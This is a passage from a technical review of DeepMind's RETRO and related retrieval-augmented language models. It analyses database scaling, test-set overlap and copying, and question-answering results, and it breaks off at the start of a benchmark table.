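DeepMind also ran the trained models on C4 with smaller databases. The scores, in bits-per-byte, for the smallest and largest RETRO models are:

| Tokens in the database | RETRO, 172 million parameters | RETRO, 7.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 2 billion | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 4 billion | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 9 billion | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 18 billion | 0.96 | 0.77 |
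| 36 billion | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 90 billion | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 180 billion | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 360 billion | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 900 billion | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 1.75 trillion | 0.82 | 0.66 |

For the larger model, a database the size of English Wikipedia makes no visible difference. Growing the database 45-fold, from 2 billion to 90 billion tokens, lowers the score by 0.02. The last fivefold increase, from 360 billion to 1.75 trillion, lowers it by 0.08, which is two thirds of the whole gain. The last doubling accounts for 0.05 of that 0.08.

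Each doubling of the database brings a larger improvement than the one before, whereas for many resources in machine learning each doubling brings the same improvement or a smaller one. From 180 billion tokens upwards, the larger model's gain grows almost exactly in proportion to the tokens added, by about 0.01 bits-per-byte for every 170 to 180 billion.

A simple model of the database would produce this pattern. The smaller sizes are round fractions of the full database, from a half down to a thousandth, which suggests that most of them are random samples (although Borgeaud and colleagues describe the one with 4 billion tokens as Wikipedia). Suppose one passage would help with a prediction and occurs once in the full database. A random half of the database has a 50% chance of containing it and a random tenth has a 10% chance, so the expected benefit grows in proportion to size. Now suppose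 any one of a hundred passages would help just as much. A random twentieth of the database almost always contains at least one of them (the probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%), so nearly all the benefit would come by that size and the curve would then flatten.

The C4 curve looks like the first case, so most of RETRO's gain there probably comes from passages that occur only once or a few times in the database. Those passages could contain rare facts that models fail to store in their weights, or be stray copies of the test pages, since either would produce a straight line.

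DeepMind reports these scores to two decimals, so a score of 0.78 can stand for anything from 0.775 to 0.785, and a database of 4 billion tokens could help the larger model by almost 0.01 bits-per-byte without changing the reported score. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits-per-byte is a reduction in perplexity of nearly 3%. The smallest model does show a gain of 0.01 at this database size. Allowing for rounding, the last fivefold increase in database size accounts for between 58% and 75% of the larger model's gain.

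RETRO also scores no worse than the baseline when it searches a database of only 2 billion tokens. It trained with a database of 600 billion, so the passages it retrieves from the smaller one must often be much less relevant than those it saw in training. Averaged over all tokens, at least, the model seems able to ignore retrieved text that doesn't help.

Designs other than RETRO's also benefit from a very large database. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a public database of 1.4 trillion tokens and placed the three best passages for each test text in the prompt of ordinary models. The full database lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 7B, a Meta model trained without retrieval, from 4.09 to 3.50 on web text and from 7.18 to 6.57 on scientific papers. With these passages, the 7B model outperformed the 13-billion-parameter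 version without retrieval. Perplexity was still falling at the largest database size, although stricter removal of passages that shared wording with the test text made the gain much smaller.

Shao and colleagues also compared the full collection with databases built from a single source. On web text, retrieving from Wikipedia lowered perplexity only to between 3.99 and 4.06, and retrieving from one archive of scientific papers lowered it to 3.87. The full collection contains far more general web text than anything else, so its advantage probably reflects both its size and its similarity to the test text.

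On question benchmarks, smaller databases give most of the gain. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* measured the probability of correct answers and found that one database token per model parameter gave a median 91% of the largest gain. For the largest RETRO model, that would be 7.5 billion tokens, a size at which its gain on C4 is barely visible.

### Number of neighbours

RETRO was trained with two neighbours per chunk, but it can use any number. Borgeaud and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 100 on C4, using the full database. With one neighbour, the 7.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 bits-per-byte, which accounts for 0.11 of its total gain of 0.12. It scored 0.66 with 3 to 20 neighbours and 0.65 with 30 or 40, then rose back to 0.66 and to 0.67 at 100. The headline score of 0.66 is slightly worse than the best result.

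The smallest model reached its best score, 0.82, with three neighbours. Its score stayed there up to 30 neighbours and rose to 0.85 with 80 or more, slightly worse than the 0.84 it had with one. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that the score worsens because each additional neighbour is a worse match than the last. Larger models evidently cope better with many passages of declining relevance.

The first neighbour's large share fits the idea that one passage usually provides the benefit. RETRO gains little from several sources, since on C4 all the neighbours after the first add only about 0.02 at best. A person checking a date, by contrast, would look for agreement between independent passages. The test does not show whether additional neighbours help more with names and dates.

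### Comparison with kNN-LM

To compare RETRO with kNN-LM, Borgeaud and colleagues set up a smaller experiment on Wikitext103. They trained an ordinary transformer on the Wikitext103 training set alone and then attached each retrieval method to it. For RETRO they froze the transformer's weights and trained only the new layers, since a RETRO model trained from scratch on so little text overfitted and did worse than the baseline. Both methods used ten neighbours per search. The perplexities on the test articles were:

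| Method | Database | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 22.96 |
| kNN-LM | Wikipedia, 4 billion tokens | 19.54 |
| RETRO | Wikipedia, 4 billion tokens | 18.97 |
| RETRO | 1% of MassiveText, 18 billion tokens | 20.33 |
| RETRO | 10% of MassiveText, 179 billion tokens | 14.95 |
| RETRO | C4, 174 billion tokens | 10.23 |
| RETRO | all of the evaluation database, 1.79 trillion tokens | 3.92 |

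With the same database, RETRO did slightly better than kNN-LM. On a separate set of validation articles the two were nearly equal, with a perplexity of 18.46 for RETRO and 18.52 for kNN-LM. RETRO needed only about 60 million database entries, while kNN-LM needed 4 billion.

The results table in the DeepMind paper lists the original kNN-LM with a test perplexity of 16.12 and a database of 3 billion Wikipedia tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues actually obtained that perplexity with the 103-million-token training set as the database, starting from a stronger baseline of 18.65. Retrieval reduced their perplexity by 14%, and DeepMind's version of kNN-LM achieved a 15% reduction with a database about forty times larger. The lower perplexity in the original paper therefore does not mean that kNN-LM is better than RETRO.

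The rest of the table shows that a database's content matters as well as its size. A random 1% of MassiveText is more than four times the size of Wikipedia but helped less, because the test articles come from Wikipedia and the sample contains little encyclopedic text. Ten per cent of MassiveText is almost the same size as the C4 collection, yet C4 gave a much lower perplexity. The weights were identical in all the RETRO rows, so changing the database alone lowered perplexity from 20.33 to 3.92. Borgeaud and colleagues warn that the 3.92 is partly due to overlap with Wikitext103 that their filter missed.

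### The Pile

Borgeaud and colleagues also compared RETRO with two larger models from 2021 on the Pile, whose 16 parts allow a comparison across subjects. RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, beat AI21 Labs' 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 on 10 parts and DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher on 9. Unlike in the comparison with GPT-3, the baseline cannot explain this result, because DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval beats Jurassic-1 only on the two collections of books and never beats Gopher.

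These are some of the scores, in bits-per-byte:

| Part of the Pile | Baseline | RETRO | Jurassic-1 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (computer code) | 0.420 | 0.199 | 0.358 | 0.367 |
| Project Gutenberg (older books) | 0.803 | 0.400 | 0.890 | 0.652 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 0.588 | 0.419 | 0.579 | 0.512 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.771 | 0.626 | 0.669 | 0.688 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.714 | 0.624 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
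| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.742 | 0.714 | 0.680 | 0.641 |
| NIH ExPorter (research grant abstracts) | 0.650 | 0.635 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Ubuntu IRC (technical chat) | 1.200 | 1.178 | 0.857 | 1.081 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (exercises) | 1.177 | 1.164 | 1.037 | 1.135 |

RETRO improves on its baseline by a median of 12% across the 16 parts. It improves by about half on code and older books, which together account for 38% of the total gain. A database is most likely to hold close matches for these texts, because programmers copy code between projects and many websites carry the same out-of-copyright books.

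Retrieval helped least with mathematics exercises (1%) and chat logs (2%). Borgeaud and colleagues write that RETRO does not outperform the baseline on these two, though their figures show these small gains. They suspect that the retrieved neighbours are unhelpful, because of what the database contains and how well the search works. The tasks themselves are probably part of the reason, since a similar exercise has different numbers and so a different answer, and a chat participant's next remark depends more on the conversation than on any stored text. Grant abstracts and patent texts improved by only 2% to 3%, although they are full of technical facts.

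On scientific papers from arXiv, RETRO gains 4% and remains well behind Gopher. A database of 1.75 trillion tokens evidently does not make up for a small network on every kind of text. These models use different tokenizers, which affects bits-per-byte slightly, but too little to change the large differences.

### NVIDIA's replication

NVIDIA's reproduction of RETRO is a more controlled test of retrieval, because its database is the corpus on which both the ordinary models and the RETRO models trained, so retrieval supplies no additional text. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text with two neighbours per chunk:

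| Parameters, ordinary model and RETRO | Ordinary model | RETRO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million and 148 million | 17.76 | 12.99 | 27% |
| 357 million and 410 million | 13.18 | 10.06 | 24% |
| 1.3 billion and 1.5 billion | 10.18 | 8.10 | 20% |
| 8.3 billion and 9.5 billion | 7.86 | 6.72 | 15% |

A model can thus benefit from looking up text that it has already trained on, presumably because its weights kept only part of it. This benefit falls by about half as models grow, from 0.45 bits per token for the smallest to 0.23 for the largest. DeepMind's gain on C4 shrinks by only a quarter. The different test texts and tokenizers may explain some of this gap. DeepMind's larger models may also have kept more of their advantage because the database held text that they had not trained on and so could not have memorised.

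### Is retrieval worth ten times the parameters?

In their conclusion, Borgeaud and colleagues claim only for "certain datasets" that retrieval matches a tenfold increase in parameters. One can check this against the published scores by estimating how large an ordinary model would have to be to match each RETRO model's score. The estimate interpolates between the baselines on a logarithmic scale of size. It requires a baseline that does at least as well as RETRO, which excludes the largest RETRO models. The last row uses NVIDIA's models and test text.

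| Test text | How many times more parameters an ordinary model needs |
|---|---|
| Wikitext103 | more than 40 |
| C4 | about 13 for the smallest RETRO model, more than 16 for the next |
| LAMBADA | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021 | 1.9 to 3.6 |
| Curation Corpus | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| NVIDIA's held-out text | 2.6 to 4.5 |

The figures are approximate because small changes in the rounded scores shift them noticeably. The claim holds for C4 and greatly understates the gain from retrieval on Wikitext103, but on the other texts the gain is a factor of one to five.

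Even on C4, RETRO needs the full database to match an ordinary model with ten times as many parameters. With a database of 360 billion tokens, the 172-million-parameter RETRO model scores 0.92 bits-per-byte, the same as the ordinary model with 368 million parameters. By the same interpolation, the three smaller RETRO models with this database match ordinary models with two to three times as many parameters, close to what NVIDIA found with 330 billion tokens.

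## Overlap tests: how much of the gain is copying

Most of RETRO's gain on web pages comes from passages that could be either sources of rare facts or stray copies of the test pages. To tell which, DeepMind and Norlund et al. both measured overlap, meaning runs of tokens shared by the test text and the retrieved text, and checked how the gain from retrieval depends on it. The two groups used different methods and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

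### Why leakage helps a model that can search

Test text sometimes leaks into the training data or the database. A parametric-only model, which stores all its knowledge in its weights, benefits from this only if it has memorised the text, and often it hasn't. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open language models, reports that scores on some benchmarks fell substantially once the developers removed leaked test text from the training data. But GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, had leaked completely, and training on the contaminated data did not raise the score on it.

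RETRO can copy the continuation of a matching chunk without having memorised it. Borgeaud and colleagues show this with the Wikitext103 article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe. Text from this article also appears on web pages in C4. The first chunk ends just before the title of Radcliffe's first cinema film, and both retrieved passages continue with the title and the rest of the paragraph. RETRO predicted the second and third chunks almost perfectly.

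The same article shows that a prediction score can be a poor measure of factual accuracy. Wikitext103 replaces rare words with a placeholder, so one film title in the test article appears as "Kill Your" plus the placeholder. The retrieved copies have the full title, *Kill Your Darlings*. A model that predicted the correct title would score worse than one that predicted the placeholder.

Retrieving text from the training data helps even when no test text has leaked into it, so a gain from doing so is not in itself a sign of leakage. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, retrieving documents that the models had already trained on gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving new documents, for models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters.

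### DeepMind's filter

Borgeaud and colleagues designed a measurement that works for any language model, with or without retrieval. They cut the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens. For each chunk they fetch the ten nearest chunks in the training data, along with their continuations, and find the longest run of consecutive tokens that the test chunk shares with any of these passages. If the run has s tokens and the chunk has m, the overlap is

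r = s / m,

which is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if the whole chunk appears in the training data. They then choose a limit α and calculate bits-per-byte from only the chunks that stay within it:

bpb(α) = (bits needed to encode all chunks with r ≤ α) / (bytes in those chunks).

At α = 100%, this is the ordinary score. At α = 12.5%, the strictest limit, the score covers only chunks whose longest shared run is at most 8 tokens, or about six words. A chunk with a longest shared run of 16 tokens has an overlap of 25%, so it counts at α = 25% but not at 12.5%.

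On C4 and Wikitext103, the baseline and RETRO both score better as the overlap limit α rises and admits chunks with more overlap. Both benefit from leakage, but RETRO benefits more. On Curation Corpus, where the summaries have no copies in the training data, RETRO's advantage is the same at every limit. RETRO beats the baseline at all limits down to 12.5%, and results on the Pile are similar. Borgeaud and colleagues take this as a sign that RETRO can generalise from its weights and its database together, and they attribute "only a modest fraction" of its gains to leakage.

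The RETRO paper gives no figure for the share of the gain that comes from copying, but that share can't be modest on every test set. Retrieval saved 66% of the bits on Wikitext103 but only 6% to 7% on the September 2021 articles, which also come from Wikipedia but have almost no copies in the database. If the two sets are otherwise alike, about nine tenths of the gain on Wikitext103 came from overlap.

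The filter can also understate copying because it measures only the longest matching run. A 64-token chunk could consist of eight separate matching runs of seven tokens, each followed by one new token. Seven eighths of the chunk would then match retrieved text, but its measured overlap would be only 11%. The filter also searches with the test chunk itself, whereas RETRO predicts that chunk from passages retrieved for the previous one, so the filter can miss a run that RETRO had access to.

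### Loss token by token

Norlund and colleagues suspected that even at low overlap, the gain might come entirely from the few tokens that do overlap. They tested this with their smaller, 425-million-parameter rebuild of RETRO, whose database of 52 billion tokens contains web pages, Wikipedia, books, news and code. They measured loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, with retrieval on and off. Retrieval cut the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on GitHub code and by 3% on Wikipedia.

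They then sorted the test tokens into buckets. A token's bucket number is the length of the longest run that ends with that token and also appears in a passage RETRO received for predicting it. DeepMind's example about the 2020 Paralympics shows how this works. The second chunk of that article begins "Originally scheduled to take place from 25 August to 6 September 2020". One retrieved passage contains "from 25 August to 6 September 2020". The other has "scheduled to be held" and "Originally due to take place between". Treating each word as one token, the buckets are:

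| Word | Originally | scheduled | to | take | place | from | 25 | August | to | 6 | September | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The count drops back to 1 at "from" because neither passage has the words "place from". It then rises with every word of the date. If the article had given the year as 2022, which appears in neither passage, that word would have gone into bucket 0 even though the six words before it matched.

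The average loss in bucket 5 was only 6% of that in bucket 0. If the correct token typically had a probability of 2% in bucket 0, it would have 79% in bucket 5. RETRO evidently starts copying once the last few tokens match a passage.

That comparison does not isolate what retrieval contributes, since many overlapping tokens belong to stock phrases that any model predicts easily. So Norlund and colleagues also subtracted each token's loss with retrieval from its loss without it. Retrieval helped on balance in every bucket from 1 up, and it almost never hurt from bucket 3 up. In bucket 0 it helped on some tokens and hurt on others, with slightly more harm than help overall. They conclude that RETRO's gains come "almost exclusively" from copying.

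The lack of a net gain in bucket 0 is strong evidence that RETRO doesn't often take information from a passage and express it in other words. But the bucket method makes copying look better than it is, because it sorts tokens partly by whether copying would have been right. When RETRO follows a passage and the test text departs from it, the departing token usually lands in bucket 0 or another low bucket. Bucket 0 therefore contains many of the failures of copying, which may hide some real gains on tokens that don't overlap.

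Bucket 0 also contains every token in the first chunk of a document, for which RETRO has no retrieved text. These tokens make up at least a sixteenth of the test text, because Norlund and colleagues truncated documents to 1,024 tokens. They don't affect the comparison between retrieval on and off, but they probably raise the average loss in bucket 0, since the start of a document is hard to predict. The 6% figure is therefore probably somewhat too low.

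RETRO could copy a lot of the test text from its retrieved neighbours. The number of tokens jumps between bucket 64 and bucket 65, and Norlund and colleagues trace the jump to cases where a retrieved neighbour is identical to the previous chunk and its continuation is identical to the current one. These duplicates may explain why retrieval cut the loss on web pages by 7%, compared with about 2% for DeepMind's model of the same size with a database of 36 billion tokens.

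Norlund and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one of the smaller RETRO sizes with about 2.5% as much data as DeepMind had, and that they compared RETRO[ON] with RETRO[OFF] instead of training a separate model without retrieval. Using RETRO[OFF] probably matters little, since DeepMind's version scored almost the same as its baseline. The smaller scale matters more, because they expect larger models to improve mainly on tokens that don't overlap. They say this would leave their conclusion intact, but they did not test it. Most of DeepMind's gain on C4 also appeared only with databases much larger than 52 billion tokens, so copying could account for a different share of that gain.

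### Copying a fact and copying a page

The two papers disagree partly about how to label the same tokens. The Paralympics date in the table above is a run of seven tokens, short enough to pass DeepMind's filter, so a gain on it counts as generalisation. Norlund and colleagues would put the year in bucket 7 and count the gain as copying. Neither label helps much in judging factual accuracy. A model that takes a date word for word from a relevant passage is grounding its output as intended, and rewording the date would not make the statement better supported.

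It matters whether the retrieved passage is about the right subject. Borgeaud and colleagues count the Paralympics dates, "Publishers Weekly" and "Tyrone" as specific facts that RETRO extracted from older text. Only the dates come from passages about the same subject. "Publishers Weekly" comes from text about other books and "Tyrone" from text about an earlier football final, and both happened to be right.

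The search does not guarantee distinct or useful passages. For the first chunk of the football article, it returned two versions of the same Wikipedia article on the 2018 final, and only the second continued far enough to mention Tyrone. For the second chunk of the *Great Circle* article, which describes a character trying to make a film, it returned two passages about other films. These could not have helped RETRO predict the next chunk, which covers the novel's reception.

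Neither overlap test shows whether the retrieved text supports a name or merely happens to contain it. "Tyrone" in the football article would fall in bucket 1, along with every "the" and comma that appears in the 256 retrieved tokens. A better test would consider only names, dates and numbers, and check whether the retrieved passage makes the same statement about the same subject.

When RETRO copies the Radcliffe article, its statements are true and the passages fully support them. But the good score doesn't show how accurate RETRO is on other subjects, because it would predict a leaked article full of errors just as well. With a near-duplicate, the next word of the test text is also almost always the next word of the passage, so the model rarely has to do the difficult part of using a source, which is working out which part of it is relevant.

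Some evidence from other systems supports the idea that copying improves grounding. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined six models' answers to 839 questions that came with source passages, using labels that mark the words the passages do not support. Models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. Other differences between the six models could explain this, so Long and colleagues also trained models to prefer answers with a lot of copying. On a test whose passages contradict accepted facts, their version of Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. This is good grounding, but it also means that the model will usually repeat a false passage's errors. These models received the passages in the prompt, so the result is about copying in general and not about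 RETRO's cross-attention.

### Removing the overlap from the database

A more direct test is to delete the overlapping text and see how much of the gain survives. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, did this for kNN-LM, the earlier system that looks up every token separately. They removed from its database every run of eight or more tokens that also occurs in the test text, together with a window of 200 tokens around it. These are the perplexities on two test sets:

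| Test set | No retrieval | Full database | Overlap removed | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 | 24% |
| PG-19 (older books) | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 | 85% |

Both rows use the same method and filter, so the share of the gain that depends on copying varies greatly with the kind of text. Wikipedia articles repeat each other's wording much more than books do. The gain also extended beyond facts. kNN-LM helped most with the word classes that the underlying model found hardest. These include names and numbers but also adjectives, whose perplexity fell by 16.3%.

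Leaked test items are easier to separate from useful sources in question answering. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters and retrieved documents from the same training data at test time. They found 14.1% of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 32.0% of the Math-500 problems in commonly used open datasets. They then dropped every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question or 26 tokens with a Math-500 problem. The gain from retrieval barely changed on MMLU, and on Math-500 it shrank but remained substantial.

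This filter removes copies of the question and keeps documents that explain the answer in their own words, which suits a test of factual accuracy. Prediction tests can't separate question from answer this way, because every token of the text is part of the answer. For their prediction tests, Shao and colleagues dropped any retrieved document that shared 13 consecutive words with the text to be predicted. This rule also removes legitimate sources that quote the same sentence, so the much smaller gain that remained may understate the benefit of retrieval.

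### Searching by words instead of vectors

If RETRO's gain depends on shared tokens, searching by shared words should increase it. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, first compared two predictors of the gain on each chunk. The number of tokens the chunk shares with its retrieved text had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the gain, and the similarity of the two texts' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.33.

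A trained RETRO model of about 630 million parameters was also tested with BM25 in place of vector search, without retraining. BM25 is a standard formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with vector search and 8.95 with BM25. The two methods find largely different passages, and only 22% of BM25's top four were among the 1,000 nearest chunks by vector. Picking the best BM25 matches out of those 1,000 takes much less compute than a full BM25 search, but it lowered perplexity only to 10.46.

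BM25 could help for two reasons. Names and dates tend to be rare words, so BM25 should be better than an averaged vector at finding passages about the right person or event. It should also be better at finding copies of the test text, and the data came from the same collection in which Norlund and colleagues found many duplicates. Perplexity can't show which matters more, and Doostmohammadi and colleagues did not test question answering or free text generation.

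### Overlap during training

Overlap also affects whether a model learns to use its database. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) retrofitted a 345-million-parameter NVIDIA model, adding RETRO's retrieval layers and training it further. They trained ten versions, each with a different cap on overlap, measured as the number of tokens, in any order, that a 64-token chunk shares with a neighbour. For each training chunk, they fetched 20 neighbours, discarded those above the cap, and gave the model the two remaining neighbours with the most overlap. At test time, they applied no cap.

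Versions trained only on neighbours with fewer than 32 shared tokens hardly learned to use retrieval, and their perplexity never fell below about 10. When the cap on shared tokens was higher, perplexity reached about 5.6, and it took fewer training steps to get there as the cap rose. A model that trains only on loosely related passages apparently learns to ignore them.

This carried over to question answering when Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann fine-tuned the models to follow instructions and gave them passages supplied with the Natural Questions benchmark. Versions that had learned to use retrieval got roughly 11% of answers exactly right, compared with 5% for those that had not. Both scores are low, but they suggest that copying is useful beyond leaked text, because a model has to copy to pick an answer out of a passage. Close matches in the training data may therefore be worth keeping, even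 though such matches in test data inflate the scores.

Norlund and colleagues proposed training on passages that resemble the text in meaning but not in wording, hoping the model would learn to do more than copy. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann partly did this by replacing one of the four retrieved chunks with a paraphrase of the input chunk, written by Llama 3 8B. The models then needed about 40% less training data to reach their best perplexity, and the version with a cap of 32 began to use retrieval too. The best perplexity was slightly worse, at 6.1, but question scores stayed about the same. However, the paraphrases kept the length and order of information of the originals and deliberately shared many of their words, so the experiment mostly adds overlap. It also started from a model that had already finished ordinary pretraining, and Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann leave open whether a RETRO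 model trained from scratch would behave the same way.

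## Question-answering and benchmark tests

Question answering tests facts more directly than next-word prediction does, because the score depends only on whether the model gives the right name, date or number. DeepMind ran one such test on RETRO in 2021, and NVIDIA ran several in 2023. For open-domain questions, both companies replaced RETRO's own search with a search system built for question answering. Those results therefore measure how well RETRO uses passages that another system retrieved, and don't test its database of 1.75 trillion tokens.

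### DeepMind's test on Natural Questions

Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, with short answers from Wikipedia. The usual metric is exact match. A script lowercases the model's answer, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and counts it as correct only if it is then identical to a reference answer.

Borgeaud and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO model on the benchmark's training questions. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia passages of about 100 words, selected by DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval). DPR uses two BERT models, one for questions and one for passages, trained to bring a question's vector close to those of passages that answer it. RETRO's own search is not trained this way.

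Thanks to left padding, every word of the answer could draw on all 20 passages through chunked cross-attention. That is about ten times as much retrieved text per chunk as RETRO had in pretraining. Borgeaud and colleagues compared the result with published scores:

| System | Exact match on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter baseline, closed-book | 30.4% |
| REALM | 40.4% |
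| DPR with a model that extracts the answer from a passage | 41.5% |
| RAG | 44.5% |
| RETRO with DPR passages | 45.5% |
| FiD | 51.4% |
| EMDR², an extension of FiD | 52.5% |
| FiD with distillation | 54.7% |

Retrieval raised the score by 15 points over the closed-book baseline. The test shows, as DeepMind intended, that RETRO's retrieval layers can take in information from any source. The layers learned from passages retrieved from web pages and books using BERT embeddings, but after fine-tuning they could extract answers from passages that a different system had found.

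But RETRO did worse than FiD, which has only about a tenth as many parameters (770 million) and also used DPR. (The 44.1% given earlier for a FiD model of this size is its score with passages from a keyword search.) The distilled version of FiD, whose search system learned from the passages the answering model had relied on, did better still. RETRO's larger network probably stores more answers in its weights, so its lower score suggests it is worse than FiD at using the passages. RETRO also stopped improving at 20 passages, while FiD improves with up to 100, which suggests the same.

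Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that RETRO relies too little on its encoder. FiD starts from T5, which Google pretrained to fill gaps in text. T5's encoder processes the incomplete text and its decoder writes the missing pieces, so the decoder can do almost nothing without the encoder. RETRO's decoder can predict most tokens quite well from the preceding text alone, and the retrieved passages only improve its guesses. The researchers write that future work should force RETRO to rely more on the encoder, but they did not test their explanation.

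Another reason may be that the position information in RETRO's cross-attention suits text that runs parallel to its neighbour, whereas the answer to a question can be anywhere in a DPR passage, so the model has to find it by its content. RETRO's small encoder may also be poor at identifying which of several names in a passage answers the question.

DeepMind did not report a test in which RETRO answered questions from its own database. RETRO might have done much worse on such a test, because the text most similar to a question is often another question.

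### RETRO++ and the best passage

Wang and colleagues repeated the test at NVIDIA with their own RETRO models and added TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites. They also tried a variant called RETRO++. It places the passage that DPR ranks first in the decoder's ordinary input, before the question, and sends the others through the encoder. The comparison includes NVIDIA's ordinary language models, which share the GPT design but are not OpenAI's models. All four systems had fine-tuning on the questions, and these are the best scores, from the largest models (8.3 billion parameters for GPT and 9.5 billion for RETRO):

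| Model | Passages in the ordinary input | Passages through the encoder | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, closed-book | none | no encoder | 36.1% | 45.1% |
| RETRO | none | all | 40.9% | 59.9% |
| GPT with retrieval in the prompt | the best one | no encoder | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| RETRO++ | the best one | the rest | 54.1% | 66.7% |

Moving a single passage from the encoder to the ordinary input raised RETRO's score by 13.2 points on Natural Questions and 6.8 on TriviaQA. RETRO already had that passage, so the gain comes from how the text reaches the prediction. A passage in the ordinary input goes through all 40 decoder layers, and the model can attend to its exact words in each one. When the passage goes through the encoder instead, the decoder receives only the output of two small layers, and only some decoder layers use it.

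On Natural Questions, GPT with one passage in its prompt beat RETRO with several passages in its encoder by 10 points, but on TriviaQA the gap was only 1 point. Chunked cross-attention is therefore a weak way to give a model retrieved passages for some kinds of questions, at least in models that learned to use it on RETRO's usual neighbours. A RETRO model may answer from its weights even when its retrieved passages contain the correct answer.

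RETRO++ beat GPT with retrieval by 3.2 points on Natural Questions and 5.8 on TriviaQA, and it scored higher at every model size. Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining with retrieval gives better accuracy than adding retrieval only during fine-tuning. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because RETRO++ was given several passages and GPT only one, and RETRO++ also has 14% more parameters.

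One of NVIDIA's examples shows why the number of passages matters. The question is who invented the first home video security system. DPR's first passage is about Sanders Associates, a defence contractor whose engineers developed the first home video game console, and GPT answered "sanders associates". The third passage is about Marie Van Brittan Brown, who patented a home security system with her husband. RETRO++ received that passage and gave her name, but GPT did not receive it. A fair test would give GPT the same passages in its prompt, a comparison NVIDIA revisits in later work with a 48-billion-parameter model.

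RETRO++ is no better than the best systems designed for question answering. With about twelve times as many parameters as the 770-million-parameter FiD model, it scored 2.7 points higher on Natural Questions and 0.9 points lower on TriviaQA. The distilled FiD scored slightly higher than RETRO++ on Natural Questions.

The advantage shrinks further without fine-tuning on the questions. In this zero-shot setting, GPT with a passage in its prompt scored 24.4% on Natural Questions and RETRO++ scored 25.9%. NVIDIA then trained both models briefly on 128,000 examples of following instructions and answering questions, which raised GPT's score to 29.8% and RETRO++'s to 31.2%. On the standard test set of 3,610 questions, a lead of 1.5 points is about 54 questions. The lead was almost the same in both tests, so it may well be real, but it is small. RETRO++ probably had more passages than GPT here too.

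### Why NVIDIA's RETRO scored lower than DeepMind's

NVIDIA's plain RETRO scored 40.9% on Natural Questions, 4.6 points below DeepMind's, although NVIDIA's model has 2 billion more parameters. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of training text, reporting 600 billion tokens for DeepMind's model and 330 billion for NVIDIA's.

The figure of 600 billion tokens is a mistake. It is the size of the database that RETRO searched during training, while DeepMind trained its models on 419 billion tokens. The two companies may have trained their models on nearly the same number of tokens. NVIDIA's largest models took 375,000 training steps with 512 sequences per step. If each sequence had 2,048 tokens, as in NVIDIA's fine-tuning runs, that comes to 393 billion tokens, and the models would have gone through some of the 330-billion-token corpus twice.

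The closed-book scores also count against the explanation that more training text gave DeepMind's models more knowledge. DeepMind's closed-book baseline scored 30.4%, 5.7 points below NVIDIA's 36.1%. DeepMind's RETRO did better only because it gained 15.1 points from the retrieved passages, compared with 4.8 for NVIDIA's.

The cause must therefore affect how well the models use passages. It may be a difference in fine-tuning, since DeepMind ran a fixed 25,000 steps while NVIDIA stopped according to the score on a validation set. The 600-billion-token database may also matter, because a larger database offers closer matches during pretraining, and Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann's experiments suggest that a model needs close matches to learn to use retrieval at all. Wang and colleagues do not mention this second explanation, and neither company tested either one.

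Two teams that trained the same design got scores 4.6 points apart, a larger gap than the 3.2 points by which RETRO++ beat GPT with retrieval on the same benchmark. Small score differences between systems from different laboratories are therefore weak evidence of how much retrieval helps.

### Nine tasks without fine-tuning

NVIDIA also compared its models on nine standard benchmarks, and in this test RETRO used its own search and its own 330-billion-token database. Most of the tasks are multiple-choice. The evaluation software adds each candidate answer to the question in turn, and the model's choice is the one to which it gives the highest probability. Wang and colleagues class two of the nine tasks, HellaSwag and BoolQ, as knowledge-intensive. The others test reading, word meaning, logical inference and physical common sense. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for GPT and then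 for RETRO, with the average change on the other seven tasks:

| Size of the GPT model | HellaSwag | BoolQ | Change on the other seven | Average of all nine |
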